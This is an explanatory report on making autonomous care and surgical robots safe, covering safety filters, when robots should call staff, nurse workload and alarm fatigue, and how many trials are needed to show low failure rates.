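0.1v + v²/4 ≤ 0.05

The highest speed that satisfies this is about 0.29 metres per second. Written as a barrier function, the rule is h = d − 0.1v − v²/4, where d is the distance to the face. It includes speed because an arm cannot stop instantly, and a filter that considered only distance could let the spoon get close to the face while moving too fast to stop in time.

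Suppose the camera misjudges the distance by 2 centimetres, so the face is actually 3 centimetres away. At 0.29 metres per second, the spoon travels 2.9 centimetres before the brakes engage. Although the filter has worked as designed, the spoon has only 1 millimetre left in which to brake, and it hits the face at about 0.28 metres per second, almost its full speed.

If the designer knows that the camera can be wrong by 2 centimetres, the filter can subtract this from every reading. The speed limit at a reading of 5 centimetres then falls to 0.20 metres per second. The approach would be about a third slower, which seems a small drawback.

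Spasms are harder to deal with because the calculation assumes that the patient's head stays still. A head thrown forward at 0.5 metres per second would cover the 5 centimetres during the robot's reaction time. The face would hit even a stationary spoon, so no speed limit can prevent the contact. The patient's safety then depends on a soft spoon and a robot arm that yields when pushed.

### What experiments have found

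*Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, James and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative experiment on a care task. The robot pulls a sleeve up a person's arm, and the main hazard is that the cloth snags. To choose force limits, the researchers measured the forces as an occupational therapist dressed seven healthy people who imitated the stiff postures common after a stroke. The robot treats a force above 15 newtons as a possible snag and one above 35 newtons as hazardous.

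Rafiq and colleagues created snags on purpose to compare a robot's responses. When the force exceeds 35 newtons, the robot pauses and lets its arm yield. It then asks the person to free the cloth, or tries to free it by moving back and changing its path. If neither works, it abandons the task.

| Response to a severe snag | Trials | Severe snags | Resolved | Outcome of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
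| The person frees the cloth | 12 | 31 | 25 | The person asked the robot to stop in six cases |
| The robot frees the cloth | 9 | 23 | 20 | The robot gave up in three cases |

Both methods took about seven seconds on average. In three further trials without these controls, the force reached 40 to 60 newtons, and the person ended each trial by pressing the emergency stop. In one logged snag, the force took 7.6 seconds to climb from 15 to 35 newtons, and the robot paused about 5 milliseconds after the force passed 35. A snag that develops this slowly leaves time for a graded response, but a spasm at the mouth would not.

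The results are encouraging, but the robot trials had only two participants, both healthy members of the research group. They could free a sleeve by hand and press a button, which many people who need help with dressing cannot do. The robot also slowed down in response to reports of pain, which would help little if the pain came from the position of the person's shoulder.

Hu and colleagues tested their filter on a da Vinci research robot that picked up needles and gauze. They placed a virtual no-go zone between the robot and its target. In ten trials each, the learned policy entered the zone every time without the filter and never with it. The simulation results were less clear-cut. Each figure below comes from 60 runs with a cylindrical no-go zone.

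| Task and type of learned policy | Entered the zone without the filter | Entered the zone with the filter | Finished safely with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a needle, reinforcement learning | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Picking up a needle, imitation learning | 100% | 5% | 12% |
| Retrieving gauze, imitation learning | 75% | 18% | 20% |
| Moving a block between pegs, imitation learning | 100% | 10% | 65% |

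Hu and colleagues prove that their filter keeps a robot safe if it starts safe. The violations in the table suggest that the proof's assumptions did not always hold, though they do not refute the proof itself. The assumption most likely to have failed is that errors in the learned model of the robot's motion stay within a measured bound.

The filter also can't give the policy a skill it lacks. With imitation learning, at least 83% of the filtered needle runs neither entered the zone nor finished the task. Those runs were safe in the narrow sense, but a surgeon would have had to take over to finish the task.

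In another test, the robot cut along a planned path on a model of a lung with a tumour, and the filter made it detour around a protected region. Such a detour would protect a blood vessel, but in a real cancer operation it might leave part of the tumour behind, because a barrier function prevents only the harm that its designer wrote into h.

Barriers can also back up other safeguards. The suturing robot in *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) tries to detect situations unlike those in its training data. If that detection fails, a barrier still keeps the tool inside a small region around the stitch, so the robot cannot pull the needle hard enough to tear the tissue.

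### Faulty sensing and false stops

The main objection to all these designs is that a monitor can be no more reliable than its sensors and its model of the body. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (2026) states that in surgery, safety filters can intervene directly only when the assumptions of their model hold. Hu and colleagues set their no-go zones by hand and leave finding them with a camera to future work. The same gap exists outside medicine, where *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) notes that one earlier filter assumes the layout of its surroundings is already known.

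This assumption is hard to satisfy in a real body. Veins roll away from needles, and organs shift as the surgeon cuts. A force of 15 newtons, which counts as normal in the dressing experiment, might tear very fragile skin.

Designers usually allow for errors and disturbances by adding a safety margin. Hu and colleagues' filter uses the worst-case position and movement consistent with its measured errors. Kim and colleagues describe a weaker guarantee for robots that face disturbances. Under it, h may fall below zero, meaning that the robot crosses the safety boundary, but only by a limited amount. A designer can allow for this by drawing the boundary far enough from the tumour.

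Safety margins do not work for every task, because some robots have to touch the part of the body they might injure. If a feeding robot's camera can be wrong by 2 centimetres, a filter that subtracts 2 centimetres from the measured distance will never let the spoon reach the mouth. For the last stretch, the robot needs protection that does not depend on measured distance, such as a force limit and a yielding arm. A force sensor is also partly independent of the camera, because it does not share the camera's blind spots.

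Another answer is to test the robot on real hardware. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robot arm for capturing space debris. Its runtime monitors detected faults that the developers had injected, but tests on physical equipment also exposed gaps that simulation had hidden. Soft tissue will probably reveal more gaps than rigid debris did.

Wider margins and stricter monitors cause more false stops, which can also injure patients. A needle robot that withdraws unnecessarily may have to puncture the patient again. A surgical robot that halts without need keeps the patient under anaesthetic for longer, and an exoskeleton that stops mid-step could cause a fall.

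False stops can outnumber necessary ones. Suppose a feeding robot's controller fails once in 100 meals, as in the earlier example, and its monitor wrongly stops one approach in 100. With 30 bites to a meal, the user would see 30 false stops for every real failure. Caregivers might begin restarting the robot without looking, much as the Therac-25's operators did when it paused for minor faults.

Some designers try to avoid unnecessary interventions. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a variant called Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes some information back to the complex one so that the safe controller has to take over less often. Others make interventions less disruptive. Rafiq and colleagues' robot first pauses and yields, and abandons the task only if that fails. Filters that correct commands are also gentler than a full stop, although Jäger and colleagues warn that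 they can make a robot chatter, or switch rapidly back and forth. Chattering could be unpleasant or even harmful while a spoon is in the patient's mouth.

How sensitive a failure monitor should be depends on the consequences of a false stop. A feeding robot can use a sensitive monitor while the spoon is still well away from the face, because a false stop usually just delays a mouthful. An exoskeleton's monitor should require stronger evidence before it intervenes during a step, and the exoskeleton should respond by finishing the step, so that the wearer stays standing even if the alarm was false.

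## When should the robot call a member of staff, and can they help in time?

A robot that has stopped safely often cannot finish the job alone. Someone has to press on the vein after the needle comes out, or help the patient back to bed. Escalation means that the robot hands a decision or task to a member of staff. The robot can also escalate before anything has failed, when it is unsure what to do next.

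### What should trigger a call?

| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The software rates two actions as almost equally good | A learned policy can be confident and wrong |
| An unfamiliar situation | The tissue looks unlike anything in the training data | Many unfamiliar situations are harmless, so some calls are unnecessary |
| A force or vital sign out of range | Blood pressure drops as the robot raises a patient | A limit that suits most patients may be wrong for this one |
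| Signs of distress | The patient grimaces or pulls away | A sedated or paralysed patient may show none |
| A request by the patient | The patient presses a button or says "stop" | Many patients cannot do either |
| A task that takes too long | The needle robot has still not found a vein after two minutes | The call comes late |

A robot needs several of these triggers because they fail in different ways. If a policy predicts the wrong position for the mouth with high confidence, the force sensor may still detect that the spoon has hit something.

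Most earlier designs for surgical robots switch control between robot and surgeon according to the stage of the task. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* proposes that the switch also depend on the robot's uncertainty. Its robot runs several versions of the policy side by side and returns control to the surgeon when their predictions differ too much.

### A simple rule for calling

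Let p be the probability that the robot's next action is an error. Acting alone then costs p × (cost of the error) on average, while calling costs the staff time and the delay. The robot should call when acting alone would cost more, which is when:

p > cost of a call ÷ cost of the error

If tearing a vein is 200 times as bad as calling a nurse, the robot should call whenever the chance of a tear exceeds 0.5%. If dropping a piece of food is only five times as bad as a call, the threshold is 20%.

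The rule assumes that p is calibrated, meaning that about 1% of the actions rated 1% likely to be wrong really are wrong. A robot that estimates the chance of a tear at 0.1% when it is really 2% would never call.

It also assumes that the person called would prevent the error. If staff prevent only half of the errors they are called about, a call is half as useful and the threshold doubles to 1%. The robot would then call less often, which saves staff time but leaves the patient at risk. In that case, the robot should have a third option, which is to abandon the task.

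The cost of a call is more than a few minutes of a nurse's time. Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025), in *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, count the harm that an unnecessary call could do by distracting the supervisor from another patient or robot. They try to minimise:

missed calls + (chance that an unnecessary call causes a failure elsewhere) × unnecessary calls

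Some robots ask the patient for help, but answering takes effort. *To Ask or Not To Ask* (2024) describes a feeding robot that might ask its user to identify a food or explain why the robot failed to pick something up. The researchers ran an online study of how such questions add to a person's workload, including when the person is watching television, and used the results to predict the burden of each question.

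### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for using confidence scores that may be badly calibrated. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that plan with language models, in a system called KnowNo. It works as follows:

1. Developers collect scenarios, such as an instruction to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter. For each scenario, the language model proposes four actions, and the software adds a fifth option for "something else".
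2. The model gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1, and a person marks the right one.
3. The developers score each scenario as 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option, so a high score means that the model did badly.
4. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and choose a cut-off, q. With N scenarios and a tolerated miss rate of ε, q is the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. For 99 scenarios and a 10% miss rate, it is the 90th score.
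5. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q. If exactly one option is left, the robot acts on it. Otherwise, it asks for help.

If q is 0.8, the robot keeps options rated 0.2 or higher. A feeding robot that rates "bring the spoon in" at 0.55, "wait" at 0.30 and everything else below 0.2 would keep the first two and ask a member of staff for help.

The guarantee comes from ranking the new scenario's score among the scores of the other 99. If all 100 scenarios come from the same source, the new score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90, and when it does, the right option is among those the robot keeps. This holds even if the model's confidence is unreliable, but the robot then has to keep more options and ask for help more often.

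The 90% is an average, so the robot could keep the right option 95% of the time for most patients and only 45% of the time for the one in ten who have a tremor. A strict guarantee also needs a lot of data, because N scenarios cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1 in N + 1. Guaranteeing a miss rate of one in 10,000 would take at least 9,999 labelled scenarios. Ren and colleagues needed about four hours to label 400 scenarios with several steps each, so labelling 9,999 at that rate would take about 100 hours.

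### How well do robots that ask for help perform?

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen. Thompson and colleagues tested a da Vinci research robot that had to pull pieces of chicken and beef into a given shape. Asking for help greatly improved success in all three tests, but the robots asked in most trials.

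| Robot and task | Success without help | Success with help | Trials in which the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, sorting toy food | 38% | 74% | 92% |
| KnowNo, kitchen tasks | 51% | 76% | 67% |
| Thompson and colleagues, moving tissue | 47.5% | 95% | 58% |

In the kitchen, KnowNo chose a correct plan 87% of the time, which met its 85% target, but completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee covers the choice of action and assumes the robot can carry it out. This would be a serious gap for a needle robot, which can choose the right vein and still miss it.

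*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a robot that predicts the outcomes of ten possible movements before it chooses one. If one outcome fits the instruction, the robot acts. If several could fit, it asks a question, and if none does, it asks a person to take the controls. When instructions were ambiguous, the robot succeeded 15 percentage points more often than a similar one that did not check its confidence. People had to intervene for only 5% to 6% of the steps, but the robots were moving cups and blocks rather than acting on patients.

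Thompson and colleagues' robot used five neural networks, trained on the same simulated data but from different random starting settings. Each network proposed a movement. The amount of disagreement between these proposals predicted failure poorly, but the way it changed over the first steps predicted failure well.

When the robot used only disagreement about position to decide when to call for help, it called for help in 23 of the 40 trials. Four of those calls were unnecessary, and the robot failed to call in two other trials when it should have. It finished only 15 tasks by itself, so the 95% success rate includes the tasks it completed with human help.

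The researchers also tried having the robot call staff when the networks disagreed about either position or rotation. This cut the missed calls from two to one but raised the unnecessary calls from four to nine. By their formula, the change is worthwhile only if an unnecessary call has less than a one-in-five chance of causing a failure elsewhere.

### Why the guarantee fails when conditions change

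The ranking argument works only if the new scenario comes from the same source as the earlier ones. This condition fails under distribution shift, when the data a system meets in use differ from the data it was tested on. If developers calibrate a feeding robot on people with steady heads, its cut-off may be unreliable for a user who has spasms. The robot might rate one wrong action very highly, discard the rest and proceed without calling staff. The guarantee is therefore weakest for unusual patients, who may need it most.

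In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) tested conformal prediction on a learned policy that controls a robot arm directly. Under familiar conditions, the method caught about 82% of the steps where the robot needed help, but only about a third of its calls were necessary. When the researchers moved the objects and added new ones, it still caught most problems but called so often that its accuracy was close to chance. A classifier trained on examples that experts had labelled step by step did much better under familiar conditions, where 80% of its calls were necessary, but it also lost accuracy when conditions changed.

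The most recent results show the same problem. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors stayed within set false-alarm limits on unfamiliar tasks. Ordinary conformal thresholds did so in at most 21% of runs. The researchers' own method, which sets targets for both false alarms and timely detection, met the false-alarm target in 40% to 86% of the runs where it produced a threshold.

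In four to seven of the 14 runs, depending on the target, the method produced no threshold because the data could not support the requested rates. This is useful for a medical robot because the manufacturer learns that the alarm is not good enough before anyone uses the robot.

### The time budget

A call helps only if someone can act on it before the robot's safe state stops being safe. This gives a simple condition:

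detection + alert + arrival + understanding < time the safe state can be held

Suppose a robot is holding a patient upright, and the patient can tolerate this for two minutes. The robot takes 5 seconds to detect a problem and another 5 to page a nurse. The nurse takes 60 seconds to arrive and 20 to understand what is wrong, for a total of 90 seconds. If the nurse first has to spend a minute making another patient safe, the total is 150 seconds and help comes too late. The robot must then be able to lower the patient by itself.

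The holding time determines how close staff must be. If a needle can stay in a restless patient's arm for only 20 seconds, a nurse has to be in the room. If a vessel could start bleeding within seconds, the surgeon must already be at the controls.

Staff called to help can take longer than designers expect to understand the situation. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* notes that a surgeon at a console cannot clearly see the patient, the robot or the rest of the team, even while operating. Someone who has only been supervising starts with less information, so the display should show what the robot was doing, why it stopped and how long it can wait.

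Calling earlier saves the most time. The University of York's *1.2.1 Considering human-machine interaction* advises that an autonomous system should anticipate clinical situations it will be unable to handle. If the robot calls two minutes before it needs help, the nurse can walk over before the holding time begins.

Early warning is difficult. Podolinsky and colleagues credited an alarm only if it came by the moment of failure. On a scale where 100 means catching every failure in time without false alarms, their detector scored 67 to 75 on familiar simulated tasks and 39 to 48 on new ones.

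### How many calls can a ward answer?

Suppose a ward has ten robots, each making six decisions an hour and calling a nurse for 5% of them. The nurses would get 10 × 6 × 0.05 = 3 calls an hour. If each call takes a nurse six minutes, including the walk, the calls take up 18 minutes of nursing time an hour, which seems manageable.

If the calls arrive at random, however, the nurse will already be busy with another robot for 30% of them. The nurse will take a little over four minutes on average to get to those calls, so about 22 of the 72 calls each day would break the two-minute limit above or come close to it.

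Waiting times also rise faster than the number of calls. If the robots escalate 10% of their decisions, 60% of calls have to wait, and the average wait across all calls rises from 1.3 minutes to 4.5. A second nurse helps a great deal. At three calls an hour, both nurses would be busy for only about one call in 25.

Even these figures are optimistic, because calls do not arrive at random. Ten feeding robots will all be busy at lunchtime, and a network fault or a bad software update could make all ten call at once. If one nurse had to answer them all, the last patient would wait 54 minutes. Each robot therefore needs a safe state it can hold for an hour, or a way to end the task without help.

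The 5% call rate is also optimistic compared with the experiments. At the tissue robot's rate of 58%, ten robots would make about 35 calls an hour. Answering them would take about three and a half hours of nurses' time every hour, so the ward would need at least four nurses for the robots alone. Those trials deliberately included many hard cases, so the rate in normal use could be much lower, but a hospital would have to measure it before deciding how many staff it needs.

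### Can the person who arrives actually help?

People who supervise automation tend to trust it too much. Agler says the risks of autonomous devices include automation bias, in which clinicians defer to a system over their own judgement even when the system is wrong. She also lists loss of situational awareness, because people who interact less with a device know less about what it and the patient are doing.

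Staff expect these problems. In *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Sujan, White and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 people about an imagined infusion pump for intensive care. The pump would measure a patient's blood sugar continuously and adjust the insulin within preset limits. The interviewees were 13 staff from an English hospital, five technology developers, four patients and four regulators.

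One member of staff worried that colleagues would glance at the pump, assume it was working and move on. Others had seen skills fade after earlier technology arrived, and feared that staff would be unable to take over when the pump failed.

A nurse doubted that the pump would save time. She adjusted pumps while assessing the patient, so automating the adjustment would free up "only seconds" and remove one of her reasons to look at the patient. *Assurance of autonomous systems in complex environments* also warns that autonomous technology could take nurses away from the bedside. They would then need more of the time budget to reach the patient and understand the situation.

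Another participant asked when the pump should call staff. If the plan allows up to 4 millilitres of insulin an hour and the patient's blood sugar still has not fallen, should the pump go up to 6, or 12, or raise an alarm? None of the simple triggers covers this case, because the pump is working normally even though the treatment is failing.

The interviews were held in 2019 about a hypothetical device, so they show what people expect rather than how well they would take over. Few studies have measured takeover directly. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* calls time the most crucial factor in a handover but finds that researchers rarely assess how well surgical systems hand over control.

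One of the closest experiments involves driving. In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, 15 licensed drivers used the console of a da Vinci robot to take over a simulated self-driving car in an emergency. The researchers paused the simulation to ask what the drivers had noticed, and also recorded the drivers' performance and self-ratings. The results can't be applied directly to surgery, but researchers could use the same method by pausing a simulated operation at the moment of handover and asking the surgeon where the instruments are.

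Evidence from emergency calls suggests that adding a person to a good machine does not necessarily combine their strengths. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* describes a Danish study of software that recognised cardiac arrests from phone calls better than human operators did. Operators given the software's help did not improve significantly. They may have lost confidence in it because of false alarms, or already been too good to improve much.

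When failures are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber real ones, as with the feeding robot's false stops earlier. Staff who get many false alarms respond more slowly or stop responding, which is called alarm fatigue. Sujan and colleagues cite an estimate that an intensive care worker can be exposed to more than 1,000 alarms in a shift. Three robot calls an hour would add only 36 in a 12-hour shift, but staff could easily miss an urgent one among the other alarms. The University of York's *1.3.1 Validation of safety requirements* recommends clear rules for when an alert sounds, a manual override, and training that maintains clinical skills.

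Too little trust is also a problem. Tom Lawton, an intensive care consultant in Bradford, regularly tries a system that weans patients off ventilators automatically. He says in the University of York's *Who decides when AI is safe enough?* that he has never left it running for more than four hours, because it eventually does something he can't understand. He may be right to switch it off, but without an explanation he can't tell a mistake from a good decision he would not have made himself.

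### Patients who cannot call for help

Some patients cannot move their hands to press a stop button, and others cannot speak a command. Voice control can also fail people who do speak. Qiu, Liu and Hao (2026), in *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care*, describe care robots that rely mainly on speech and have trouble with hearing loss, accents and noise. In one study, people with dementia found a robot harder to use than a smart speaker or a tablet because they had to remember its name to address it. Qiu and colleagues also found that few studies report how caregivers should step in when the system is uncertain.

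Developers have tried to use whatever movement a person has. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) notes that *FEAST*, the feeding robot described earlier, lets users create their own gestures. One of the two people who tested *WAFFLE* at home had previously controlled *FEAST* by nodding.

*Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) describes a robot that users steer through sensors that detect their muscle signals, but the physical stop button is on the robot's head, for a researcher or caregiver to press. During the study, a steering error caused the arm to touch the user's torso, without injury. The motors are designed to stop when they meet too much resistance, which protects a user who cannot reach the button.

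Many patients are safer if the robot waits for permission. The feeding robot in *SPARCS* (2022) approaches only after the user opens their mouth, so a user can refuse by doing nothing. This suits someone who tires easily or cannot speak. It is less reliable for a person with dementia, who might open their mouth to talk or yawn. It also doesn't help a patient who needs to stop the robot after it has begun to approach.

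Some protection has to work without any signal from the patient. Chang, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *Design of a Breakaway Utensil Attachment for Enhanced Safety in Robot-Assisted Feeding*, made a 3D-printed utensil holder that snaps under too much force. In drop tests, one version broke at the target of 65 newtons. This equals the factory limit for clamping the face and is more than four times the median force at which healthy volunteers felt pain at the jaw muscle. A frail user would therefore probably need a weaker holder, which can be made by changing the depth of a slot.

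If a patient can't understand the robot at all, it seems sensible for a carer who knows them to write down, before the first session, how the patient shows pain or fear. Unless the robot can reliably recognise those signs, someone who can should stay in the room.

### Safeguard or scapegoat?

Many people believe that having a human in the loop makes an autonomous system safe. In *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, all participants expected the surgeon to be physically present even while the robot did the work. The experiments give this view some support, since human help doubled the tissue robot's success rate.

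But the helpers in those experiments were supervising only one robot and had no other patients to look after. Ren and colleagues state that KnowNo's guarantee depends on the person helping faithfully, so it no longer holds if a tired nurse picks the wrong option.

The opposing view is that the person is mainly there to take the blame. One concern in the interviews about the infusion pump was that responsibility for incidents might be pushed onto clinicians. Sujan and colleagues make a similar point about the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Over-reliance on the automation is often named as a contributing factor, but critics object that this focuses on the individual and neglects the wider system.

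Each view is right about some robots, and the time budget helps to show which view applies to a given robot. Staff are a real safeguard if they can arrive and understand the problem before the holding time runs out. Otherwise, naming staff as the safeguard protects the manufacturer more than the patient, whatever legal duties of oversight the staff have.

Manufacturers should treat human help like any other safety component and measure how often it fails. They could stage failures without warning during simulated shifts, with staff who are also caring for other patients, and count how many errors the staff stop. If a safety argument assumes that staff stop 99% of the errors they are called about, but they stop only 80% in the simulation, the manufacturer should expect 20 times as many of those errors to reach patients as it had assumed.

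## How many trials would prove a low failure rate?

If a safety argument depends on a robot arm pressing too hard in at most one meal in 10,000, someone has to show that the arm meets that rate. The most direct way is to run the robot many times and count the failures. The number of trials needed is simple to calculate but often discouragingly large.

### The rule of three

Suppose a robot fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not change the odds of another. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. The upper confidence bound is the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at a chosen level of confidence. For 95% confidence and no failures, it is the p that satisfies:

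(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p). Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, n is about 3/p, a result called the rule of three. A developer needs about 3,000 failure-free trials to show a failure rate below one in 1,000, and about three million to show one below one in a million.

The 95% confidence level describes how reliably the test catches a robot that fails too often. A robot with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher would complete 3,000 trials without a failure at most 5% of the time. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, stress that this is very different from a 95% probability that the failure rate is low enough.

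Small experiments prove very little by this measure. Hu and colleagues' safety filter passed all ten real-robot trials on each task, but ten trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

Showing that hazardous situations arise with the feeding robot in fewer than one in 10,000 meals would take 30,000 meals without one. A hundred users eating three meals a day would reach that number in 100 days, which is expensive but possible. To show directly that serious injuries happen in fewer than one in a million meals, the same users would need more than 27 years without a serious injury.

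A robot also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. One that fails on average once in 3,000 trials is three times better than a limit of one in 1,000, yet it has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. For a 90% chance, its true failure rate would have to be about one in 28,000.

### What one failure costs

If the robot fails once, the bound has to allow for both zero failures and one:

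(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

A single failure raises the required number of trials by more than half, to n ≈ 4.7/p. The table shows how many trials would support a failure rate below one in 1,000.

| Failures seen | Trials needed | Failure rate in the trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 1 in 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 1 in 3,150 |
| 5 | 10,500 | 1 in 2,100 |
| 10 | 17,000 | 1 in 1,700 |

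The developer has to choose the number of trials in advance. Suppose it plans 3,000 trials but extends them to 4,700 if it sees one failure, and passes the robot if there isn't a second. A robot with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and further extensions would raise its chance of passing again.

A bound calculated from clean trials is also valid only if someone notices every failure and the trials represent real use, as *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* points out. If a robot's grip causes bruises that appear the next day, observers might miss half of them, and the true bound would be twice the calculated one.

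### Why real trials carry less information

Trials on patients are rarely independent. Patients at one hospital tend to be alike, and the same few operators set up the robot each time. If a nurse at one site positions the arm badly, every patient there faces the same extra risk. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, which is the factor by which clustering shrinks the number of trials:

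design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of trials at each site and r is the correlation between the results of two trials at the same site. With 50 trials per site and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The 3,000 trials provide about as much information as 870 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from one in 1,000 to about one in 290.

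A correlation of 0.05 is strong for rare failures. Once one trial at a hospital has failed, any other trial there has about a 5% chance of failing, compared with 0.1% for a trial chosen at random. The developer can't estimate the correlation from a run without failures, so they must take the figure from experience with similar devices.

Adding hospitals helps more than adding trials at each one. The 3,000 trials above came from 60 hospitals, which by this formula could never provide the equivalent of more than 60 ÷ 0.05 = 1,200 independent trials, however many patients each treated. Spreading the same 3,000 trials over 120 hospitals would make them equivalent to about 1,360 independent trials.

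The formula is only a rough guide when failures are this rare. Under a beta-binomial model, in which each hospital has its own failure rate, the original 3,000 trials would provide about as much evidence as 1,500 independent trials. The model also implies that using more hospitals is better.

The same problem affects repeated use by one person. If 30 people each eat 1,000 of the 30,000 meals, the same correlation means the meals provide only as much evidence as fewer than 600 independent ones. Vulnerable groups get even fewer trials. If one patient in ten has fragile veins, as in the earlier example, 3,000 blood draws without a failure include only about 300 from that group, which supports an upper limit of one in 100 on their failure rate.

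Failures can also cluster in time. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models this with one extra number, the probability that a failure follows a failure. If that probability is 50%, the developer needs about twice as many clean trials. If it is 100%, a clean run of any length gives no more information than its first trial.

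### The classic case against testing alone

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing cannot establish the low failure rates required of aviation software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for about ten billion hours on average, or over a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

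Developers might instead fix bugs as they find them and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, removing six bugs cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

Redundancy does not solve this problem either. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, and the versions vote on each output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, two will almost never fail together. But if a shared mistake makes them fail together once in ten million hours, 100 years of testing would probably not reveal it, and the system would be hundreds of times less reliable than calculated by assuming independence. In Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of one program, versions failed together far more often than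 they would have if their failures were independent. The same objection applies to a robot whose safety argument multiplies the failure rates of a controller and its monitor, since this also assumes that they fail independently.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record predicts. For an observer with no earlier beliefs about the software, the chance that it survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is:

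t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the software has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without one and a 10% chance of running for another 9,000. To be confident that it will run much longer, an observer must have had strong reasons to trust it before the test. A good development method rarely provides such reasons. If a method has succeeded all n times it was used, the same reasoning gives it a probability of (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) of succeeding next time, which is 90% after eight successes.

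Both papers are persuasive about failure rates near one in a billion hours, but medical robots may not need rates that low. Littlewood and Strigini observe that human surgery is known to be quite failure-prone, so a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk. Butler and Finelli call anything between one failure in 1,000 hours and one in ten million "moderate". One serious injury in a million half-hour meals, or one in 500,000 hours, falls within that range.

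Butler and Finelli also show that testing is easier for systems that act rarely. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing to meet their target, while one that receives a single input a month needs 16 days. Software that chooses one vein per patient could benefit from this if developers have enough scans to test it. The policy that moves the needle lacks this advantage because it acts many times a second, and each test with a real needle would take longer than a tenth of a second.

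### Starting from evidence about the design

Conservative Bayesian inference is a reply to these arguments. In a Bayesian analysis, the analyst starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it after each trial. Normally the analyst must assign a probability to every possible rate, and usually has to invent some of these probabilities. In the conservative version, the analyst uses only statements that the developer can defend and assumes the worst case consistent with them.

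Suppose a developer is 90% confident, before any trials, that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 uses. This is the engineering goal, e. The developer wants to claim a rate p of less than one in 1,000. In the worst case, a robot that meets the goal only just meets it, and one that misses the goal is only just worse than one in 1,000. The odds that the robot is bad start at 10 to 90 and shrink slightly with each clean trial. The developer reaches 95% confidence when they fall to 1 to 19. If c is the prior confidence, the number of clean trials is:

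n ≈ ln(19 × (1 − c) ÷ c) ÷ (p − e)

| Confidence before the trials | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,700 |
| 50% | 3,300 |
| 80% | 1,700 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

Strong evidence about the design therefore cuts the number of trials needed from 3,000 to 830, while weak evidence means the method requires more trials than the rule of three. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a death to support the claim that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Their method requires 69 million if there is 90% confidence beforehand that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if that confidence is 10%.

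The last row of the table shows the method's main weakness, which is that it requires no trials if the developer is already 95% confident in the claim. Most of the saving in trials comes from the prior evidence, so a sceptic should examine that evidence.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) lists successful use elsewhere, detailed analysis of the code, and the quality of the development process as possible evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on simple safety subsystems without machine learning, because engineers can verify them by conventional methods. For a feeding robot, that would mean basing the 90% mainly on the clutch and the backup controller rather than the learned policy.

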